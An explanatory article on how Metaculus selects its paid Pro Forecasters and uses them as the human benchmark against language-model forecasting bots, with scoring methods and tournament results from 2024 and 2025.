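# Metaculus Pro Forecasters as a human benchmark for AI forecasting bots

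## Who the Metaculus Pro Forecasters are and how they are chosen

The Metaculus Pro Forecasters, or Pros, are a small group of people whom the forecasting platform Metaculus pays to estimate the chances of future events. Metaculus recruits them from among its own users, largely on the accuracy of their past forecasts, and assigns them in teams to work for government agencies, nonprofits and research groups. Since 2024, a team of ten Pros has also served as the human benchmark in Metaculus's tournaments for bots, which are programs that use language models to research and answer forecasting questions without human help. Comparing bots with the Pros means little unless the Pros are highly skilled forecasters, so the way Metaculus chooses them matters for every tournament result.

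### Metaculus and its questions

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast. Users state probabilities and receive scores, but stake no money. Every question has resolution criteria, which set out in advance which events will count as which answer. When the outcome is known, an administrator resolves the question by recording the answer, and forecasters receive their scores. Some questions fail at this stage. According to the Metaculus FAQ, administrators voided a question about when a fusion reactor would reach ignition because it did not clearly define "ignition", so nobody received a score.

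Most questions take one of three forms. A binary question has the answer Yes or No, and the forecaster gives a single probability. One example from 2026 was whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. A numeric question has a quantity as its answer, such as the number of vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, and the forecaster spreads probability over a range of values. In a multiple-choice question, the forecaster divides 100% among options, exactly one of which will be correct. One example is "Which AI world will come to pass before 2050?", whose options include several scenarios for how advanced AI might first arrive.

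Metaculus combines its users' forecasts on each question into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Outliers have little effect on a median: if five users forecast 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 90% on the same day, the median is 30%, and it would still be 30% if the last forecast were 50%. According to Metaculus, the Community Prediction is often more accurate than any individual user, because people's errors tend to cancel out unless the whole group errs in the same direction.

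### The work of a Pro

Metaculus started the Pro programme in 2022. In *Metaculus Year in Review 2022*, Gaia Dempsey, then the company's chief executive, describes it as a response to the uncertainty after war broke out in Ukraine. Metaculus recruited more than 30 candidates and set up a process to review information that might do harm if made public. One of the first assignments was a report on the risk of nuclear escalation in Ukraine, for which the Pros gave probabilities and their reasons.

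In a larger project that year, Metaculus used a grant from the FTX Future Fund to collect forecasts that looked much further ahead. The questions were about statistics tracked by the data publisher Our World in Data, such as the cost of sequencing a human genome and the number of nuclear warheads in the world. Nearly 20 Pros took part, with at least ten on every question. They answered 20 questions, each for dates 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years away, and the public could forecast on the same 20 and ten more. Only the two nearest dates, 2023 and 2025, have passed, so readers can judge the later forecasts only by the Pros' earlier records and written arguments.

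In January 2023 Metaculus opened a tournament with the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, about the spread of zero-emission vehicles in the United States. Metaculus's *Climate Tipping Points* (2023) describes two rounds. The first covered trends that affect adoption. The second asked for conditional forecasts of how many such vehicles there would be if a given policy passed and if it did not. The difference between the two forecasts hints at the policy's effect, but a policy may also be more likely to pass if electric cars are already selling well. Under the rules, comments that dealt with this problem would earn higher marks.

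The best-documented client work concerns respiratory disease. Metaculus and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed a seasonal process in which Pros update their forecasts as news comes in and the CDC receives monthly reports. Metaculus's *Respiratory Outlook 2024/25* (2024) covers a season that involved eight Pros and had support from the National Science Foundation. Five Pros joined the next season. For example, in Metaculus's *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update* (2026), dated May 15, forecasters gave a 2% chance that the World Health Organization would declare an international emergency that year over a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship. They reasoned that people usually pass the virus on only after acute symptoms begin, which makes quarantine easier. They also gave a central estimate of 3,498 US measles cases in 2026, with a 50% chance that the total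 would fall between 2,850 and 4,445.

Written reasons are a large part of what sets the Pros' work apart from an ordinary tournament. Philipp Schoenegger, one of the first Pros, explained the difference in *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*, an interview published by the Federation of American Scientists. In a public contest, users who share a good argument help their rivals win, whereas the Pros' terms reward sharing it. Schoenegger also described how he would forecast when the reign of Elizabeth II would end. He would begin with base rates, such as average life expectancy and how often British monarchs abdicate, and then adjust for the queen's good health and whatever else he read. The simple model never accounted for more than half of his final number.

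Little public information is available about the Pros' pay or the fees clients are charged, and the page on which Metaculus offers the Pros to clients lists neither. The page introduces a few of them by name, including Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The reported size of the group varies by date, from Dempsey's 30-odd recruits of 2022 to "about two dozen" Pros in the Federation's interview a few months later. Any one project uses only some of them.

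### The selection criteria

In its report on the Our World in Data project, Metaculus listed five requirements for Pros. A Pro had to have scored in the top 2% of all Metaculus users, forecast on at least 75 questions that had since resolved, forecast for a year or more, covered several subjects, and left a history of comments explaining the forecasts. The Federation of American Scientists wrote at the time that users earned points for being right, for doing better than other users, and for forecasting early, so the score used for the top 2% did not measure accuracy alone.

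In July 2026, Metaculus wrote that every Pro had at least 176 resolved questions and that the median Pro had more than 900. Metaculus estimated that every current Pro "has ranked, at minimum, in the top 0.1%" of the platform's forecasters, and that the median Pro was nearer the top 0.02%.

Those percentages are impressive but easy to misread. If five of ten Pros are in the top 0.02% of a single ranking, the ranking must include at least 25,000 people, while the Our World in Data report put the whole community at "over 2,000 forecasters". The larger pool presumably includes many people who tried the site a few times and left, and outranking them is not difficult. "Has ranked" could also refer to a best-ever position, which would overstate the usual standing of anyone whose results go up and down. The counts of resolved questions are harder to misread and are a better measure of how much evidence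 there is about each Pro's skill.

### Superforecasters and other paid forecasters

"Superforecaster" is a registered trademark of Good Judgment Inc., a separate organisation from Metaculus, though journalists and researchers often use the word for any very good forecaster. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, the research team from which the company grew. The team entered a forecasting competition for the US intelligence community and beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The first version of *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), which compares language models with Metaculus's experts, called those experts superforecasters, but its author changed the term after learning of the trademark.

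Good Judgment's selection process looks similar to Metaculus's. It recruits from its public site, Good Judgment Open, and draws on the top 2% of forecasters there, according to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021). Candidates need a record of at least 100 questions. The recruiting notice that a user called Bayesian quotes in *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?* also mentions the quality of comments, collegiality and a three-month probation. Some people are both Pros and Superforecasters, including Robert de Neufville and Jared Leibowich, whose essays Metaculus has published. The two groups are still separate, and their records come from different questions, so a bot's result against one does not necessarily hold for the other.

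Metaculus is also not the only platform to use the title "Pro Forecaster". Foretell, which later became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, invited 50 paid Pros in 2021. According to Vanessa Pineda's *Foretell's Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02* (2021), the organisers looked for high scorers with as few as ten scored questions. INFER's *Pro Forecasters* (2022) invited applications for another 10 to 15 places from people who had proved themselves on sites such as Metaculus. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program* (2025) offers $200 a month for 8 to 10 hours of work, or $20 to $25 an hour. Nothing suggests that Metaculus pays the same.

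### Are the Pros skilled or lucky?

In the summer of 2026, Good Judgment and Metaculus publicly disputed the distinction between Pros and Superforecasters. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected to claims that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters and insisted that Metaculus Pros are not Superforecasters. He wrote that Superforecasting is a "research-backed, team-based process" and not another name for being good at forecasting. Metaculus replied on July 8. It quoted the essay as describing Pro selection as "whoever ran hottest last quarter" and called this a mischaracterization, saying that it chooses Pros on records that span several years. It added that it also runs its Pros in teams and combines their views. The quoted phrase does not appear in the copy of the essay that was online in August, in which Hatch says that Metaculus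 has good forecasters and that Good Judgment respects their work.

Choosing forecasters by their average scores is risky because those scores reflect luck as well as skill. A platform that promotes the people with the highest averages will promote a disproportionate number who were lucky. Since luck does not carry over, their later averages will tend to fall back towards everyone else's, an effect known as regression to the mean.

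How far they slip depends on the length of the record. Suppose that the average forecaster scores 0, that forecasters' true long-run averages vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that luck moves the score on any one question by a standard deviation of 30 points. Over *n* independent questions luck partly cancels, and its standard deviation in the average shrinks to 30/√*n*. If skill and luck both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of a forecaster's true average is the observed average multiplied by 25 / (25 + 900/*n*). For someone who has averaged 15 points, that gives:

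| Resolved questions in the record | Share of the lead likely to last | Expected future average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Foretell's minimum in 2021) | 22% | 3.3 |
| 75 (Metaculus's early minimum) | 68% | 10.1 |
| 100 (Good Judgment's minimum) | 74% | 11.0 |
| 176 (shortest record of any Pro in 2026) | 83% | 12.5 |
| 900 (roughly the median Pro in 2026) | 96% | 14.4 |

The result depends heavily on the inputs, which are illustrative. If true averages varied by only 2 points instead of 5, a forecaster would be expected to keep 44% of a lead measured over 176 questions and 80% of one measured over 900. Real questions are also not independent. One surprise can affect twenty questions about the same war, so 900 questions carry less information than the formula assumes. Even so, one lucky quarter is a poor explanation for a strong record over several hundred questions, and Metaculus has the stronger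 argument on this point.

The figures describe the Pros' records in July 2026, which may be much longer than the records Metaculus first used to choose them. Under the early rule, 75 questions and a year would have been enough. This difference matters less than it might seem, because forecasts a Pro makes after selection are better evidence of skill than earlier ones. The luck that helped someone get picked cannot have affected the later forecasts.

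There is also independent evidence that skill lasts. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) cites a growing body of research in which forecasters with accurate records tend to stay accurate, and uses two seasons of a geopolitical tournament to study how best to identify such people. Two seasons is short compared with a career, though. Schoenegger had made about 6,000 forecasts on Metaculus in 18 months, but when it came to whether such results predict an edge over ordinary forecasters for the next four decades, he said, "I honestly think we don't know yet." Forecasting many questions reduces the effect of bad luck on any one of them, but only records that run over many years can show whether a method that worked in 2022 will work in a different decade.

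The bot tournaments test the Pros again each season on events that were still in the future when Metaculus selected the Pros. Metaculus reported that in spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot on the questions they shared. This result is hard to attribute to luck in the Pros' earlier forecasts, but it compares them with bots, not with the users Metaculus didn't select.

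## How the Pros are compared with bots, and the first two tournaments in 2024

Metaculus opened its first AI Benchmarking tournament on July 8, 2024, with $30,000 in prizes for the makers of the best bots. When it announced the series, Metaculus said it was testing AI on forecasting because good forecasts take a mix of abilities and because nobody can train a model on answers that do not exist yet.

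### Live questions and hidden forecasts

It is easier to test a bot on events that have already happened, a method known as backtesting. This risks leakage, because the model's training data may include the outcome or its searches may return an article written after the event. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called its forecasting bot "superhuman" based on a backtest. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses and outside research, describes several problems with that claim. On 177 past Metaculus questions, the bot had a Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better) of 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. But its developers had applied a statistical correction to the bot's forecasts and not to the crowd's. Without the correction, the bot scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Wrong dates in Google's index may also have let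 later news into the bot's searches, and an informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result.

Live questions rule out leakage, but a bot could still do well by copying other forecasts. The first season's rules, set out in Metaculus' *Q3 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament*, let a bot use any public forecast that a human could find, including those on Metaculus. So Metaculus favoured questions with no close equivalent elsewhere, hid the Community Prediction while bots were forecasting, and had the Pros work in a private project. Bot makers also had to keep their own opinions out of the forecasts. They could improve a bot mid-season, but they could not preview its forecast on an open question and then adjust the bot.

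### Combining the forecasts

The bots answer all of a season's questions, usually 300 to 400, and the Pros answer about 100 of them. Metaculus then merges the forecasts on each shared question into one for the Pro team and one for the bot team. On a binary question it takes the median probability. On a multiple-choice question it takes the median for each option and rescales the medians to add up to 100%. Suppose three forecasters divide their probability among options A, B and C as 60/30/10, 50/10/40 and 20/50/30. The medians are 50, 30 and 30, which add up to 110, so the team forecast becomes roughly 45%, 27% and 27%. On a numeric question Metaculus averages the distributions. If half the team expects a figure near 100 and the other half a figure near 200, the team forecast has two peaks and little probability at 150.

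With dozens of bots in the field, some will beat the Pros by luck. Metaculus compared the problem to tossing 100 fair coins five times each, of which about three will land heads every time. For example, in late September 2024, during the first season, a bot running on Claude ranked 40th among the bots but first in accuracy against the Pros. It had given 1% to a question about a music award that resolved Yes. This badly hurt its rank among the bots but didn't affect the comparison with the Pros, who had not forecast that question. By the end of the season, the Pros were ahead of every bot that had answered at least half of the Pros' questions.

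To avoid mistaking a bot's luck for skill, Metaculus committed in advance to a single comparison between a bot team and a Pro team. In 2024 it ranked the bots on questions that the Pros had not answered, favouring bots with high and consistent scores, and kept the top ten. It then tried teams of different sizes from these ten and chose the size whose median forecast scored best on the same questions. Metaculus simplified this procedure in 2025. The questions that both bots and Pros answer decide the result but play no part in choosing the team, so a bot cannot join it through good luck on them.

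One event can settle several related questions at once, so Metaculus gave each question in a group of *N* logically related ones a weight of log₂(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 1). Three such questions get 0.5 each and together count as 1.5 questions. Metaculus acknowledged that the exact weights are a matter of judgement, but they noticeably affect results over a short record. In the same September standings, the weights moved one bot with more than 100 forecasts from 18th place to 36th.

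### The head-to-head score

Metaculus bases its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, this log score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe. It penalizes overconfidence heavily. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.009 to the log score if the event happens and subtracts about 2.3 if it doesn't.

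A peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. If three people give 80%, 60% and 40% to an event that then happens, their peer scores are about 49, 6 and -55. Peer scores depend on who else took part, and they always add up to zero on a question. An ordinary peer score averages over the whole time a question is open, while a spot peer score uses only the forecasts standing at one moment, which in the bot tournaments is when the question closes.

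The head-to-head score is a spot peer score with only two participants, the bot team and the Pro team. When a binary question resolves Yes, it is:

100 × ln(bot probability / Pro probability)

When the question resolves No, the formula uses the probabilities each side gave to No. Suppose the bots forecast 90% and the Pros 80%. If the event happens, the bots gain 100 × ln(0.9/0.8), or 11.8 points. If it does not, the bots lose 69.3 points, because they gave No a 10% chance and the Pros gave it 20%. Over many such questions, the bots would have a positive total score only if the events happened more than about 85% of the time.

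Reversing the logarithm converts an average score into a ratio of probabilities. An average of -20 corresponds to e^(-0.2), or about 0.82, which means the bots gave about 18% less probability than the Pros to what actually happened, using the geometric mean over all questions. This difference is relative, so where the Pros gave 50%, a typical bot forecast would be 41%.

On numeric questions, the score instead depends on the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value, and Metaculus evidently halves the difference. It keeps curve heights between 0.01 and about 35, which would allow a gap of 816 points, but the FAQ gives the maximum peer score as 408. For the related Baseline score, which compares a forecast with pure chance, Metaculus explained that it divides by two so that numeric and binary questions have similar averages. With this halving, a score of -20 means that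 the bots' curve was about 33% lower at the true value. This does not affect 2024, when every question was binary.

### Unequal conditions

The two teams answer the same questions under different conditions. In 2024, bots had 24 hours for each question, and human forecasters typically had one to three days. For 2025, Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark* announced random opening times and some windows of only one or two hours, to make it harder for people to help the bots. By spring 2026, the Pros had three days and the bots had the last hour and a half of that period. The longer window gives the Pros more time for research, though a bot can finish in minutes. Bots also have more recent news because they forecast last, unless the Pros return to update their forecasts.

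In 2026 the Pros could also see one another's forecasts and discuss each question in the comments. This mostly favours the Pros, because one person who notices an important detail in the resolution criteria can tell the other nine, while the bots on the bot team exchange nothing before Metaculus combines their forecasts. The Pros could probably do this in 2024 too, since Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* quotes a Pro who agreed with "other forecasters" that China's youth unemployment rate would probably fall in August 2024. Discussion can also spread a mistake. On this question, the Pros gave only a 6% chance that the rate would exceed 18%, while the bots gave 62%. The rate did exceed 18%, which is worth 234 points to the bots under the formula.

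The way the teams are selected, by contrast, favors the bots. Metaculus picks its Pros for their earlier records, but it chooses the bot team after the season, from dozens of entrants, based on their results in that same season. A bot whose maker has just switched to a better model can make the team immediately, and one that has broken down is left out.

Numeric questions, which joined the tournaments in 2025, give bots two more advantages. The first is that a program can submit a curve of almost any shape. On questions about a count, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, some bot makers placed sharp spikes on the whole numbers and nothing in between, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". This raises the score without any better knowledge of Airbus, and a person drawing a curve on a screen would struggle to match it. Metaculus converts such questions, when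 it finds them, to a format that allows only whole numbers. The second advantage is that Metaculus's software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range, so bots avoid the penalty for their worst errors. The website also stops humans from entering such forecasts, but a person who sees the warning can fix the mistake, while a poorly built bot may miss the question.

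### The third quarter of 2024

Fifty-five bots entered the first tournament, and the selection procedure chose nine of them for the bot team. *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, 2024) compared the team's median forecast with that of the ten Pros on 113 shared questions. The bots' average head-to-head score was -11.3, with a 95% confidence interval from -21.8 to -0.7. If the two teams had been equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would have appeared by chance less than 4% of the time (*p* = 0.036). The results are therefore fairly good evidence that the Pros were better, but the size of their lead is very uncertain.

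For a sense of scale, Liptay imagined a series of events that each have a 50% chance of happening. Someone who forecast either 28% or 72% at random would score about -11.3 against someone who always forecast 50%.

The bots tended to overestimate how likely events were. When the bot team forecast about 29%, the event happened 12% of the time. On the team's five worst questions, it forecast between 70% and 75%, the Pros forecast much lower, and the answer was No each time. The Pros were better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities came closer to how often events occurred. But on the fifth of questions where they gave the highest probabilities, they forecast 83% on average and the events happened 72% of the time. A bot maker can partly correct consistent overestimates by lowering every forecast, for example from 30% to 20%.

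Such a correction cannot make up for missing knowledge. Liptay also measured discrimination, the difference between a team's average forecast on questions that resolved Yes and its average on questions that resolved No. It was 36 percentage points for the Pros and 21 for the bots. The Pros were willing to forecast below 2% or above 90%, whereas the bots stayed nearer the middle.

The bots' forecasts were also inconsistent with one another. For example, Metaculus asked separately whether the total value of all cryptocurrencies on a given date would be above $1.5 trillion, above $2 trillion, and between the two. The last two probabilities should add up to the first. On questions of this type, the bot team's sum averaged 1.24 times what it should have been, compared with 1.02 times for the Pros. Most individual bots did worse than the bot team.

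The bots did best on questions where the Pros had been confident and wrong. Liptay attributed these results mainly to luck, since the Pros were reasonably well calibrated over the whole season. The Pro median also beat each of the 34 bots that had answered more than half of the Pro questions, 31 of them by a statistically significant margin. However, this compares a combined forecast with individual ones, and combining forecasts usually improves accuracy.

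### The fourth quarter of 2024

The next tournament had 44 bots and 402 questions. The Pros answered 122 of these, which counted as 96 after weighting. This time the bot team selected for comparison with the ten Pros had only one member, pgodzinai. It was selected because its Baseline score on the bot-only questions was 29.0, compared with 28.4 for the median of the top two bots and between 25 and 27 for larger teams.

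Phil Godzin, a software engineer, had built the bot in 15 to 40 hours. Its scaffold, the code around the language models, sent related questions to a model together to keep the answers consistent, which addressed one of the bots' main failings in the previous season. The bot gathered news from two services and used only one prompt and two models to collect eight forecasts, three from GPT-4o and five from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It then dropped the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the other six, so even a team of one bot combined several forecasts.

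The bot scored -8.9 against the Pros. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the 95% interval as -18.8 to 1, with a *p*-value of 0.079.

| | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Bots entered | 55 | 44 |
| Shared questions | 113 | 122 (96 after weighting) |
| Bot team | Median of nine bots | One bot |
| Head-to-head score | -11.3 | -8.9 |
| 95% interval | -21.8 to -0.7 | -18.8 to 1 |
| *p*-value | 0.036 | 0.079 |
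| Discrimination, Pros | 36 points | 44 points |
| Discrimination, bot team | 21 points | 26 points |

Both the Pros and the bot were well calibrated this time, but the Pros were better at distinguishing questions that would resolve Yes from those that would resolve No. On questions that resolved Yes, the bot's forecasts averaged 50% and were spread almost evenly from low to high.

Some of the bot's mistakes came from bad information. It forecast a 3% chance that Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year, using a market value of $1.2 trillion. The Pros had the correct value, $3.6 trillion, and forecast 72%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot gained 124 points because of its error. On other questions, the bot was unlucky or the Pros knew more. It forecast a 12% chance that Miami's lowest temperature in December would be at least as high as Anchorage's highest.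 The Pros forecast 86%, the answer was Yes, and the bot lost 197 points.

### Metac Bots

Metaculus also runs simple bots of its own, the Metac Bots, which cannot win prizes. They share one prompt but each uses a different language model, so differences in their results are more likely to come from the models than from the code around them. According to Metaculus, the current version searches for news, runs a prompt of about 30 lines five times and combines the five answers. In the prompt for binary questions, Metaculus asks the model to state how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the question could resolve No, and one way it could resolve Yes. Metaculus also reminds the model that the world usually changes slowly.

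Three Metac Bots competed in the first tournament. The one using GPT-4o finished near the top, ahead of many elaborate systems. The one using the older GPT-3.5 came last of 55 bots and scored worse than if it had answered 50% every time. Much of the error came from poor information. In one example Metaculus described, the GPT-4o bot gave a 99% chance that Tim Walz would stop being the Democratic candidate for vice president by October 1. It misread the question because its news sources did not show that he was already the candidate.

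In the fourth quarter, Metaculus ran four copies of its bot, each with a different model. OpenAI's new o1-preview averaged 6.6 points per question against the other bots, followed by the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6), GPT-4o (1.3), and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (-9.9). The newer models did better, although the intervals around the top three scores overlapped. Metaculus also switched news services between the two seasons, so a change in a copy's rank does not isolate the effect of its model.

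### The claim that bots were closing the gap

Metaculus announced the fourth-quarter results under the headline "Bots Are Closing the Gap". The score had moved from -11.3 to -8.9, but Metaculus also reported that this change was not statistically significant. If the two seasons are treated as independent, their intervals imply that the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 12-point decline to a 17-point improvement. At full weight, the single question about Miami and Anchorage lowered the bot's season average by about two points, nearly as much as the whole 2.4-point improvement.

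The two scores are also not directly comparable, because one came from the median of nine bots and the other from a single bot, and Metaculus deliberately chose more uncertain questions for the second season. On discrimination, where the Pros had their clearest advantage, the bots made almost no relative progress, scoring 58% of the Pros' figure in the third quarter and 59% in the fourth. The Metac Bots' scores were better evidence that language models were improving at forecasting, but they compared bots with other bots.

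The loss of statistical significance also did not mean that the bots had caught up. With a *p*-value of 0.079, the data were consistent with the teams being equal, but also with a Pro lead of 18 points. One reader pointed out that a comparison on a single question would also have failed to reach significance, whatever the true gap. Metaculus conceded in the comments that the title was "a bit dramatic".

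## 2025: the Pros keep a large lead

In the first quarter of 2025, Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions to tournaments that had previously asked only Yes-or-No questions. It also changed how it chose the bots that would face the Pros. The Pros' lead was larger that quarter than in either season of 2024, and it grew slightly in the second quarter.

### The new questions and the new bot team

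The first-quarter tournament had 424 questions, of which 57% were binary, 22% multiple-choice and 21% numeric, according to Metaculus. The Pros had two days for each of their questions, while the bots had an hour in the first quarter and two hours in the second.

Under the new rule, the bot team always has ten members. Metaculus still ranks the bots only on questions that the Pros did not answer, but it now adds up each bot's spot peer scores on those questions and picks the ten bots with the highest totals. It uses totals because a bot that answers only a few questions can get a high average by luck. Metaculus chose the rule before it knew the results.

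Choosing the bot team by scores on the shared questions instead would give the bots a sizeable false advantage. Suppose 45 bots are equally skilled, and their average scores on those questions differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The ten highest would still average between 6 and 7 points above the field, and all of that luck would count as skill in the comparison with the Pros.

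These changes also make 2025 harder to compare with 2024. The bots faced new kinds of question, and the team was a different size. Metaculus gave less weight to groups of related questions in 2024, but counted every shared question in full in 2025. It also changed how it chose questions for the Pros. It picked them by hand in the first quarter of 2025, to cover varied themes and avoid related outcomes, and sampled them mostly at random in the second.

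### The results of the first two quarters

The Pros answered 100 questions in the first quarter and, excluding four that Metaculus voided, 96 in the second. Metaculus then removed the remaining void questions and those it could not match between the two tournaments, which left 96 questions from the first quarter and 93 from the second.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Bot makers | 34 | 54 |
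| Metac Bots | 11 | 42 |
| Questions in the bot tournament | 424 | 348 |
| Shared questions scored | 96 | 93 |
| Head-to-head score | -17.7 | -20.03 |
| 95% interval | -28.3 to -7.0 | -28.63 to -11.41 |
| One-sided *p*-value | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Binary questions only | -9.8 | -14.8 |
| Multiple-choice only | -37.5 | -32.9 |
| Numeric only | -8.7 | -23.2 |

Chance is a very poor explanation for either result. Even the end of the second-quarter interval most favorable to the bots has the Pros ahead by more than 11 points. Metaculus also ranked the Pros and bots individually on the shared questions. In both seasons, the ten Pros took the first ten places and a Metac Bot came 11th.

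In July 2024, Metaculus opened a public question on whether the winning bot of any quarterly tournament would beat the Pros' combined forecast before the third quarter of 2025. The 42 people who forecast on it gave this a 19% chance. The question resolved No on July 20, 2025, three months before Metaculus published its second-quarter analysis.

### Where the bots lost points

The bots did worst on multiple-choice questions in both seasons. A score of -32.9 means they gave the correct option about 28% less probability than the Pros did. There were only 24 such questions in the first quarter and 17 in the second, so the size of this weakness is uncertain.

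The new question types explain much, but not all, of the bots' decline since 2024. On binary questions alone, the bots scored -9.8 in the first quarter of 2025, about the same as their -11.3 and -8.9 in 2024, but fell to -14.8 in the second quarter. Metaculus cautions that the Pros' larger lead on the other question types may "partly explain" the wider gap in 2025.

Some of the losses had little to do with forecasting judgement. In a mandatory survey of prize winners after the second quarter, one bot maker blamed the bot's biggest loss on a mistake with millions in a numeric question. Another reported that about 30% of individual runs failed on numeric and multiple-choice questions, often because the model's percentiles were out of order. For example, a model might give 27.9 for a lower percentile and 25.3 for the 90th, which is impossible. Many bots also shared a bug in the code that read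 multiple-choice answers, and Metaculus had to relaunch eight questions because of it. Other bot makers stressed missing information, and two advised opening the web pages linked in a question because an ordinary news search could miss the source that would decide the answer.

The bots won the individual first-quarter questions that Metaculus has highlighted. One asked whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. The Pros forecast 78%, noting that he had been at many of Donald Trump's events since the election, while the bots forecast 20% because they found no report that he planned to go. He did not attend, which is worth about 129 points to the bots.

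The other question asked whether a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of the Quarterly Cup, a contest on the main site with 617 participants. The Pros saw that the two bots in the contest were in 277th and 299th place and gave the event a 0.7% chance. The bots forecast 81%, partly because they had not found those rankings. The Metac Bot using OpenAI's o1 climbed to 25th, so the answer was Yes. On these figures, the bots gained about 475 points, enough to raise their season average by five. Without this question, the Pros' lead would have been about 23 points instead of 17.7.

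### Why four seasons showed no trend

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released stronger models between the summer of 2024 and the summer of 2025, but the bot team's scores against the Pros did not improve. Metaculus concluded that it could not tell whether the scores were rising or falling. It noted that a constant gap of about -15 would fit all four seasons, and that value lies inside all four intervals. The average score, weighted by precision, is -14.9. If the true gap had stayed at that average, the four scores would vary at least this much about 31% of the time.

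With about 95 questions a season, the comparison can detect only large changes. The head-to-head score varies by roughly 40 to 50 points from one question to the next, so the difference between two seasons has to reach about 13 points to be statistically significant. A real improvement of five points could easily be missed or look like a decline.

The bots and the Pros may also both have improved. The ten Pros had practised working together, and those Metaculus asked said that teamwork and borrowing one another's methods had helped them more than AI tools had. To look for progress among the bots, Metaculus followed the Metac Bot that used GPT-4o, whose prompt changed little. It finished 4th of 55 in the first season, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96, which suggests that its competitors were improving. However, the copy using Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell less steadily, finishing 13th,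 42nd, 34th and 54th, and ranks also depend on who enters. Metaculus called the evidence of progress on binary questions weak.

### Models and scaffolds

Plain Metac Bots did very well against other bots in 2025. The one using o1 won the first-quarter tournament, and the one using o3 came second of 96 in the next tournament. Metaculus concluded that the choice of model mattered more than the scaffold. One competitor reported quitting after nine months of work because a one-line prompt to a leading model did better.

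That conclusion calls for caution because most competitors had avoided o1 and o3 because of their cost. The Metac Bots were therefore often running a better model than their rivals, and their high ranks do not show how much a good scaffold would have added to the same model. The o1 bot, which ranked first overall, also fell behind competitors' bots when only binary questions were counted.

Comparisons between bots that use the same model are more informative, and some favour scaffolds. In the first quarter, a hobbyist's bot, twsummerbot, used GPT-4o with software tools and 50 to 100 model calls per question. It averaged 5.5 points against the other bots and came 8th, while the plain GPT-4o bot averaged -5.5 and came 44th. In the second quarter, TomL2bot averaged 9.5 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 4.6 for the plain version, although the intervals overlapped. Most other bots did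 little or no better than the plain versions of their models.

The second-quarter winner, Panshul42, wrote one research report on how often similar events had happened and another on the details of the case, then combined five forecasts from several models. It scored 5,899 points, against 5,131 for the plain o3 bot, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025), the bot won $7,550, and its maker released the code.

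### A second comparison with the Pros

In July 2025, Janna Lu of George Mason University tested newer models on the 2024 questions. The experts in Lu's paper, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, are evidently the Pros, since Lu describes them as ten forecasters whom Metaculus hired to answer some of the questions in its bot tournament. However, Lu counts 157 shared questions from the third quarter, while Metaculus scored 113.

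Lu gave 12 models summaries of news articles and asked each for five forecasts per question. The main set had 334 questions from July to September 2024, and a second set had 130 from later that year. This was a backtest, run after the outcomes were known, but the models' training data ended before the questions opened. For the second set, Lu had saved the news on the day each question opened, which kept later articles out. The best model on the main set, o3, had nearly the same Brier score on both sets (0.1352 and 0.1375), so leaked news probably did not help it much.

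The paper's main conclusion is that the experts were far ahead, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against 0.1352 for o3. But these numbers aren't directly comparable, because the experts' figure is their median score across questions and o3's is an average. A median is little affected by rare, large errors. If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance and nine happen, their median Brier score is 0.01 and their average is 0.09.

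The experts' average was 0.1573, slightly worse than o3's, but o3 answered all 334 questions and the experts answered only 157, so the scores don't show which was better. On the second set the experts scored better, averaging 0.1222 on 41 questions, compared with 0.1307 for the best model, o3-pro, on all 130. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the experts' scores. Metaculus's live tournaments are much better evidence for the Pros' lead in this period because they compare Pros and bots on identical questions.

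### The fall 2025 tournament

In September 2025, Metaculus replaced its quarterly tournaments with four-month seasons, each with $50,000 in prizes. It published no comparison with the Pros for the fall season, and in 2026 it treated the comparison from the second quarter of 2025 as the most recent. It does not appear to have explained the gap. According to Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, most questions in the new format would come from the main site, so that it could compare bots with another human benchmark, the Community Prediction. Having this second benchmark may be part of the reason for the gap, but it cannot be all of it, because the Pros returned in spring 2026 under the same format.

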